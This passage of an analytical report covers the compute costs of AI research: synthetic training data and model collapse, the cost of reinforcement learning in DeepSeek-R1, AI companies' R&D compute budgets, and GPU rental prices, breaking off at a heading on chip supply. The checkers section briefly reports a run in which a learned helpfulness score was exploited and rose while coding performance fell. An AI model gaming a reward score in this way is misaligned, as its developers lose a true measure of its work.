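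The gain also depends on what the developer would have used instead. The web text in this study was unfiltered, so rewriting it provided some of the improvement that a good filter would have. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% text rephrased with DatologyAI's BeyondWeb method and 60% web text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold gain. The gain was only 2.7-fold over a mixture that contained Nvidia's synthetic data. Since DatologyAI rewrote carefully selected pages, some of the 7.7-fold gain probably came from the selection.

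The comparison with Cosmopedia is harder to interpret because Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens, and DatologyAI had to repeat them when the training run needed more. The longest run used 400 billion synthetic tokens, or about 15 passes through Cosmopedia, so BeyondWeb's advantage there partly reflects how much text each method supplied.

Bigger generators did not reliably write better training text. Kang and colleagues had models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was better than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but the largest model did no better, and its clear-prose versions were worse. DatologyAI found only a marginal gain from 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both results support using a generator of 8 billion parameters or fewer for rephrasing. This saves compute, because the 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times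 as much as the 8-billion one. These results don't show how large a model a developer needs for hard mathematics or long reasoning, where the generator has to solve the problem itself.

These studies can take more computing power than producing the data they examine. Based on the chips' peak speeds, 70,000 A100-hours equal roughly 23,000 H100-hours, almost four times what the final SYNTH corpus took. An AI system that looks for better ways to write training data would need the same computing power.

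### When human text is scarce

Most of these comparisons gave the model as much web text as it could use. SynPro is more relevant to the data shortage because, in their main experiments, Yu and Xiong gave each model only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They report the results in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same score in a single pass.

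| Model size | Human text available | Effective tokens with repetition | Effective tokens with SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

At the two larger sizes, SynPro slightly beat a model trained on the same number of tokens of fresh text on average, but results varied by test. With 1.1 billion parameters, the SynPro model scored 45.9% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 40.6% for the fresh-text model. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 49.2%, compared with 52.6%. SynPro turns many documents into questions and answers, and its usefulness score favours text that helps with tasks in that form. Part of its advantage may therefore come from practice in answering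 questions, which a developer could also provide after pretraining. However, SynPro kept most of its lead over repetition when both models received this extra training.

The benefit of synthetic data depends heavily on how the generator rewrites documents. At the smallest size, full SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, while the same two kinds of rewriting without reinforcement learning closed only 39%. DatologyAI likewise found that having a model simply continue existing pages was little better than repeating them.

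SynPro can also work without a stronger generator. Yu and Xiong built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, and it produced 32 billion effective tokens, nearly as many as the usual generator. They still relied on other models to judge its writing, but the result suggests that a developer that already has the strongest model could get more from its existing text.

### Model collapse

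When each generation of models trains on text produced by the last, rare information may disappear and the models can get worse. Shumailov and colleagues called this decline model collapse.

Rare facts can disappear by chance when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose a fact appears on average once in a training set, and each model reproduces facts at the same rate as they appeared in its training data. The next training set will omit the fact about 37% of the time, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 63% after three generations and 84% after ten. Common facts survive much longer, so the text becomes more uniform before it becomes obviously bad. Real models can lose rare facts faster because they tend to overproduce likely wording and common examples.

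The strongest warnings about synthetic data come from studies whose conditions differ from ordinary pretraining. The original work, as Kang and colleagues explain, concerned repeated training on a model's own output. Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even one round could do damage, and that as little as 1% synthetic text was enough to harm a 124-million-parameter model trained on the BabyStories dataset. Their theory used simplified models such as regression, and many of the language experiments were small or involved a single task.

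One response is to keep the human text. In the example above, a fact cannot vanish if the original document stays in every training set, although the document's share of the data shrinks as synthetic text accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for adding synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. Feng and colleagues proposed checking synthetic text before training on it. Filtering removes mistakes, but it can't restore a fact the generator left out, and a filter that rejects unusual text could worsen the loss of rare material.

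Evidence from larger experiments mostly supports these replies. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse when they mixed rephrased text with web text. Their results with generated textbooks were closer to what the theory predicts, perhaps because the generator writes a textbook from a few keywords and what it learned in training, rather than from a human document. But they tested only one generation, so their results are little evidence of what would happen after ten.

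SynPro runs for three rounds, and in each one its generator rewrites the original documents, not its earlier output. Keeping the synthetic text from earlier rounds also helped. The method closed 79% of the gap to fresh text when Yu and Xiong kept it, and 57% when they discarded it after each round.

Training the generator to stay faithful to the source made a larger difference to the text itself. When the trained generator turned documents into questions and answers, 96.1% of the results were faithful, compared with 34.8% for the untrained generator. A developer who used the untrained generator and rejected the unfaithful results would have to generate almost three times as much text to keep the same amount. Even the trained generator's prose was somewhat more predictable than human writing, so some variety was lost.

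Synthetic data can also lose variety within a single round. The SYNTH team first tried varying its instructions to one large model, but the questions remained too similar. It then trained a separate model to write questions and, for each call, randomly chose the question's type, difficulty, intended reader and other features. A fifth of the questions had no straightforward answer, so that a model trained on them would learn to correct a false premise or admit uncertainty.

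### What compute cannot supply

To create the SYNTH dataset, models processed only about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and wrote about a thousand times as much text. On the subjects of those articles, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH was more accurate than Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Among claims that could be checked against the articles, 79.3% of the SYNTH model's were correct, compared with 65.7% of Qwen3-0.6B's.

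The advantage did not extend to subjects missing from the sources. *It's All Training* reports a test of a larger SYNTH model on 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. The model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects in its sources, and when it did answer, its accuracy on checkable claims fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model with about as many active parameters, declined 7% of the time and got 81% of checkable claims right. Generating another hundred versions of each SYNTH article would not have taught the model about the missing subjects.

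A small specialist collection can therefore be worth more than a lot of extra GPU time. The SYNTH team generated 460 million tokens from 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and articles. Training on the generated text raised the 600-million-parameter model's score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. At the rate for the main corpus, generating that text would take about 35 GPU-hours, or $70, far less than the cost of the decades of engineering that went into the standards.

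Compute can produce new examples when a program can work out the answers. For its arithmetic exercises, the SYNTH team started with about 3,000 templates, changed the numbers at random and had a program calculate each solution. The team could make as many correct exercises as it liked, but only of the types in the templates. For harder problems, a model can make many attempts and keep those that pass a check, but the failed attempts use compute too.

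## What does it cost to train a model on its own attempts?

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model writes its own training data, so the developer has to keep generating text throughout training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

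### From attempts to an update

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. Each update of the model has four steps:

1. The training program picks 32 problems.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each. Each complete attempt, with its reasoning and final answer, is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model chooses at random among likely tokens.
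3. A checker compares each answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A smaller program also checks the format.
4. The training program changes the parameters so that the tokens in better rollouts become more likely and those in worse rollouts less likely.

The size of the change depends on how a rollout compares with others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

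If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Using the group's average reward instead avoids the memory and computation that the second model would need.

### A worked example

R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 updates on 512 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. Rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run and 65,536 towards the end. The table assumes an average of 8,000. Since writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, the total is:

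FLOP ≈ 8 × parameters × rollouts × tokens per rollout

| | R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 32 × 16 = 512 |
| Rollouts in total | 5.3 million |
| Tokens in total | 43 billion |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| GPU-hours at peak speed | 3,500 |
| GPU-hours reported | 101,000 |

Each rollout therefore took about 68 seconds of GPU time and cost just under 4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Utilisation was about 3.5%. It would have been 1.7% if rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, or 7% if they averaged 16,000.

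Denain and Wu give two ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so the same run would cost roughly three times as much with the appendix's figures. R1-Zero fits the lower range better unless its rollouts averaged more than about 11,500 tokens.

### Where the GPU time goes

Generation is slow mainly because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes, each fetch takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. If the chip is writing only one rollout, the arithmetic takes 0.3% of that time. Writing many rollouts at once lets the chip use each parameter it reads for all of them, but it would need about 300 rollouts to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each rollout also needs a stored record of its earlier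 tokens, which takes up more memory as the text grows.

Rollouts also finish at different times. If a batch averages 8,000 tokens per rollout and the longest has 32,768, the average rollout finishes in about a quarter of the time the batch takes. At 50 tokens a second, the longest would take about 11 minutes. To shorten this wait, DeepSeek used a small extra module to predict several tokens ahead so that the main model could check them together, according to its preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

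Another solution is to train and generate at the same time on separate chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. Generation takes only a third as much arithmetic as training and was spread over four times as many GPUs, so each generating GPU did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as a training GPU. If the training GPUs reached 40% utilisation, the generating GPUs would have reached about 3%, and the average across all 80 would have been 11%.

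In this arrangement, the generating GPUs receive new parameters while their rollouts are still in progress, so a rollout may start with one version of the model and finish with another. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when training could run up to eight updates ahead of generation. The model reached about the same final accuracy as with generation in separate batches, but with less compute. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis considers strict alternation between generation and training too wasteful to be practical at scale.

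Some finished rollouts teach the model nothing. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. For n attempts with a probability p of success, the chance of this is:

chance of a wasted group = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

When a model makes a group of 16 attempts at a problem, the group is wasted if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The chance of this is almost zero when the model solves the problem half the time, 19% when it solves it 90% of the time, and 85% when it solves it either 99% or 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 108 attempts on average to produce one useful group. Khatri's team left wasted groups out of the updates and permanently removed problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the accuracy the model eventually reached, but only the second saved GPU time by avoiding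 useless attempts.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained its public model, R1, with additional stages, including some in which it imitated selected examples. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the costs at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples to imitate | 5,000 | $10,000 |
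| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the cost of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that cost at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports other estimates ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer without a strong base model would have to pay for one first.

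The table also leaves out experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s before the full-size run. The company did not publish the cost of these experiments. If experiments and failed runs took 82% of GPU time, as they did in the Olmo 3 project, the total for R1 would be about $1.6 million.

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to measure how accuracy grows with compute. They fitted this curve to the share of new mathematics problems a model solved:

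accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

For their largest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was 64.5% and B was 1.7. At that B, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 76% of its eventual gain, a second doubling takes it to 91%, and a third to 97%. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, fitted to the same data wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

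The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. In a comparison of recipes, the one from the largest run was the best, with a ceiling of 61%. In another comparison, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer rollouts and larger batches slowed progress at first but led to higher accuracy in the end. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

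A short test can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong recipe, just as testing on a small model can lead them to pick the wrong architecture. The fitted curves help, but they need fairly long runs. Khatri's team excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits and used 3,500 to 4,000 for each initial test. In later tests, curves fitted to 8,000 GPU-hours of training predicted the result at 16,000, only twice as much. Magnusson and colleagues chose between data recipes using a fiftieth of the target compute, but they were right only about 80% of the time.

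It is less clear whether the leading companies get good returns from more reinforcement learning. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that they do not. In OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training compute.

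Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that Khatri's recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100, so his estimate is very sensitive to improvements in method.

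Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it used so little to begin with. Khatri's team put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used to train its base model. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the combined total by only about a third, but another tenfold increase would multiply that total by about 3.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. The following January, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains to more reinforcement learning.

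Shorter reasoning could make rollouts cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that in December, but its price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold. However, Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from models learning to make good use of longer outputs. An AI researcher trained this way may therefore need more GPU time to run, as well as to train.

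### Checkers and environments

Checking an arithmetic answer takes almost no computation. Other tasks need an environment, which is software where the model acts and a program measures the result. One example is a copy of a code repository with its tests. DeepSeek's checkers used no GPU memory but were often slow, so the company ran them while the GPUs worked on other attempts.

Testing an attempt can cost more than generating it. A test suite that runs for ten minutes on eight ordinary processor cores costs about 5 cents, assuming a price of 4 cents per core-hour, while generating one of R1-Zero's attempts costs 4 cents.

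Writing the problems can cost far more than the GPU time. R1-Zero's training run went through its problems 1.6 times, with about 26 attempts at each. If an expert charged $500 to write a problem and its checker, the cost would be $19 per attempt, or 500 times the GPU cost. More attempts at each problem would lower this cost, but a problem stops being useful for training once the model nearly always solves it.

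DeepSeek kept this cost down by using existing exam and contest questions. For more than 7,000 programming problems without public tests, it had an earlier model write programs that generated tests, then kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones. It excluded mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

For writing and other tasks without a single correct answer, DeepSeek trained a model to score the responses. These scores are easier to exploit than checks for a correct answer. In one run, the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage.

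### When feedback is slow

Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long. R1 was rated 2,029 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, while V3 was rated 1,134. On a benchmark of repairs to real software, R1 solved 49.2% and V3 solved 42.0%. The gain was smaller on the tasks that took longer to check, though slow tests may not explain the whole difference.

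Extra GPUs could produce more attempts in each round of training, but the model would still have to wait for the results before it could learn from them. R1-Zero's training took 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. In each round, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts and made 16 updates from them. If every round had to wait a day for results, training would take almost two years, and with a laboratory test that took a week, it would take more than 12 years.

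A developer could start new rounds before the old results arrived, but those results would come from an increasingly outdated version of the model, and training on rollouts that are too old harms learning. It could also train on quick tasks and hope that the skills carry over to slower ones. In one stage of R1's development, training focused on reasoning raised the score on AIME, a math test, from 59% to 74%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, only from 50.1% to 55.8%.

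Training an AI researcher on the results of its own experiments would also use GPUs to run those experiments. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had included a five-minute experiment on one GPU, the experiments would have taken about 444,000 GPU-hours, over four times as many as the whole training run. If each had instead included an 84-hour experiment on a billion-parameter model, the experiments would have taken 447 million GPU-hours and cost about $890 million. Ten thousand H100s would need five years to run them. Five-minute experiments are much cheaper, but they would reward changes that quickly improve a small model, and some of those changes would fail in a large one.

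## How much can AI companies afford to spend on experiments?

OpenAI could pay for a training run that included $890 million of experiments, but almost no other organisation could. It spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of this, or $480 million, went on the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

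### How reliable the estimates are

OpenAI has not published this breakdown. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents, which used projections for the last quarter of the year, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for customers) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total for training and research would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%.

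The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Denain and Wu only had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, then compared each period's spending with the cost of the models released one quarter later.

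| | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The margin of error comes from repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rental price and any unknown FLOP counts. Within each repetition, utilisation and price were the same for every model, because a mistake about the market would affect all of them in the same direction.

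These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's whole $141 million budget. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the $141 million still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of the company's own hardware, so its true share may be below 12.3%. The figures support the claim that final runs are a minority of the spending, but they can't reliably rank the three companies.

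Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip some experiments. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to use as training data. Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three uncertain estimates are not enough to tell whether it holds in general.

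The shares also limit how many full-size experiments a company can run. With the other 90.4% of its budget, OpenAI could have repeated all its final runs about nine times, but only by giving up small experiments and synthetic data altogether. MiniMax could have repeated its final runs about three times. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would also have paid for about 27 million of the $170 training runs used earlier as an example.

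### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

A company pays for a GPU whether or not the chip is busy. Final runs keep chips busy for weeks, while experiments waste time on crashes, debugging and waiting between jobs. If final runs take a share s of the money, their share of the arithmetic is:

FLOP share = s × u₁ ÷ (s × u₁ + (1 − s) × u₂)

Here u₁ is the utilisation of final runs and u₂ is the utilisation of experiments. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% and its experiments 10%, the final runs would have done 24% of the arithmetic for 9.6% of the money. If the experiments reached only 2%, as experiments on very small models may, the final runs' share of the arithmetic would be 61%.

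Low utilisation is partly an engineering problem, so AI agents could improve it without new chips. Raising utilisation from 10% to 30% would triple the number of experiments a company can run for the same money. OpenAI reports that its agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few came. OpenAI has not published utilisation figures, so the saving in GPU time is unknown.

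### OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets since 2024

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) implies a similar figure. It estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, and that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, half of which is $8.5 billion. The share spent on serving customers rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025.

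If OpenAI also divided its 2026 spending evenly, research and development would get $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. OpenAI has not said how it will divide the money, and much of the increase could go toward serving customers.

A bigger research budget also doesn't always lead to bigger final training runs. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI first had to run experiments to learn how to use these methods, and Epoch AI argues that the company lacked both the time and the experimental compute to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

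Anthropic published more direct evidence in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to separate the cost of serving customers from the company's other costs.

| | All compute | Serving customers | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
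| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion | at least $1.20 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

The rest of Anthropic's compute spending, at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, went to free access to Claude. The $5.93 billion in the last column for Anthropic combines final training runs, experiments and its own use of Claude, which would include any agents that do research. Anthropic does not separate these. If final runs took 10 to 23% of that total, as at the other three companies, about $4.6 billion to $5.3 billion was left over the six months for experiments, data and agents.

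### Customers want the same chips

Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. An experiment can therefore cost the company sales as well as the rent on the chips. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion of revenue on $2.38 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving. If it could have sold more at the same prices, a $170 experiment would have displaced nearly $1,200 of revenue.

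That is an upper estimate because the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less than average, sales partners would have taken part of any extra revenue, and experiments can run when customers need fewer chips. Even so, Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute to research, training and internal use, up from at least 51% a year earlier. It presumably expects better models to bring in more than the sales it gave up.

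SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, rents some of its computing power to rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which Tom's Hardware expects to happen in December 2026. SpaceXAI's researchers cannot run experiments on the chips that Anthropic is using. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have to compete for chips with other parts of their parent companies, which need them for other AI products and, at Google, for cloud customers.

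### Revenue, investors and long contracts

An AI company can spend more on compute than it earns only as long as investors cover the difference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2024, and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

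Anthropic's revenue then overtook its compute spending, which fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports. The ratio rose again in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute spending of $18.8 billion for January to September, so Anthropic must have spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about 58% of that quarter's sales. That was more than it spent in the previous two quarters combined.

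About half of the third-quarter bill was for compute that Anthropic had rented at short notice. The company said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

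At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. But it has signed contracts for about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within a year, while it currently spends about $39 billion a year on all its compute. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

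If sales disappoint, long contracts could leave Anthropic with idle chips that its researchers could use at almost no extra cost, even as it had less money for everything else. This is because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments however little it uses. It could save some money by ending the SpaceXAI contract, which either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. The chips may also fail to arrive. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports Anthropic's warning that some of its partners might be unable to raise the money to buy them.

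### What a GPU-hour costs

The price of renting GPUs determines how many experiments a budget can buy, and it rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. This increase of almost 40% cut the number of experiments a fixed budget could buy by more than a quarter. On-demand GPUs, rented without a long contract, were sold out, and customers who had them would not give them up.

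By autumn, such on-demand H100s rented for about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page from the rental company Akash. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an update that October, lists Amazon's price as $5.97 an hour for time reserved and paid for in advance. On-demand prices are usually higher than contract prices, so these figures do not show that the H100 has become more expensive since March.

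Prices for newer chips are further evidence of a shortage. The investor Tunguz found that Nvidia's B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than the older H200 in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, but $1.80 more in 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the demand to the capital that Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories have raised. Investors' money therefore lets the companies that receive it run more experiments, but it also raises the price of computing power for everyone else.

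Electricity is already part of the rental price, and at ordinary rates it is a small part.

### Are OpenAI's researchers running more experiments?

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase went along with greater use of Codex, its coding agent. This is what one would expect if agents let each researcher do more, but OpenAI itself notes that its available compute also grew significantly. The number of experiments depends on both:

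experiments per researcher = GPU-hours per researcher ÷ GPU-hours per experiment

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. If researchers' share of that capacity, their number and the size of their experiments had stayed the same, each researcher could have run four times as many experiments without help from agents. Researchers could also run more experiments by making each one smaller. In August, GPUs were moved from Astra to other models because of security rules. If those models needed less compute to train, the same GPUs could have run more experiments on them.

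OpenAI published the trend in the number of experiments, but not the number itself. Experiments per GPU-hour, grouped by model size, would show more clearly whether agents are using the chips more efficiently. But more experiments would not mean faster progress if the additional ones taught researchers little.

### What a university group can buy

A university group with $100,000 could train about 590 copies of the billion-parameter example model at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Market prices and ordinary code change that number considerably. The last column of the table uses the slower *LinMix* speed, 146 GPU-hours per run instead of 84.

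| Price per H100-hour | Cost of one run | Runs for $100,000 | Runs at *LinMix*'s speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $143 | 700 | 400 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $198 | 505 | 290 |
| $3.39 (on-demand median, autumn 2026) | $286 | 350 | 200 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, October 2026) | $503 | 200 | 115 |

A group with $100,000 may not be able to afford the contract prices. An eight-GPU server at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $165,000 for a year, so the group would have to share one or pay the on-demand price. Many academics instead use clusters that belong to their university or government, where they wait for a turn rather than pay by the hour.

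A few hundred runs are enough for some useful research. The group's budget would easily cover Gundlach and colleagues' final comparison of transformers and LSTMs, or Gu and colleagues' architecture search. But the models that Magnusson and colleagues trained to test predictions from small experiments would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour, 16 times the budget. The example model would cost about $17,000 to train with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The group could afford five such runs, so it could hardly check whether its best ideas work in larger models.

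AI agents would use up the money even faster. The median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 worth of them a day. If one researcher in the group did the same, the $100,000 would run out in less than six months, leaving nothing for experiments. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, it would run out in two weeks.

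## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

Buying compute at short notice is expensive, as Anthropic found in 2026, because factories need years to make many more chips. Managers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest maker of advanced AI chips, said in October 2026 that demand still far exceeded what they could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

### From wafer to server

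An AI accelerator is a GPU or similar chip built for the calculations in neural networks. Manufacturers make it in four steps:

1. A chip factory prints processors onto discs of silicon called logic wafers.
2. A memory maker stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processors with data quickly enough to keep them busy.
3. A packaging plant mounts processors and memory side by side on a layer of silicon that carries signals between them. TSMC calls its method CoWoS.
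4. An assembler builds the finished accelerators into servers, and a data centre installs them.

A shortage at any step limits the final output:

finished accelerators = the smallest number that any one step can supply

Each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators needs two processors and eight stacks of memory. If Nvidia got 200,000 processors, 640,000 memory stacks and enough packaging for 120,000 accelerators in one month, it could finish only 80,000 accelerators before the memory ran out. It would have 40,000 processors left over, and another logic factory would only add to them.

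According to the research firm TrendForce, cited in UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*, Nvidia noticed the shortages first and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and even glass-fibre cloth for circuit boards. Google and other companies failed to reserve some parts in time, and the mismatch between parts severely limited their growth. Google seems to have caught up since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Google's own accelerators shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

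### Logic wafers and packaging

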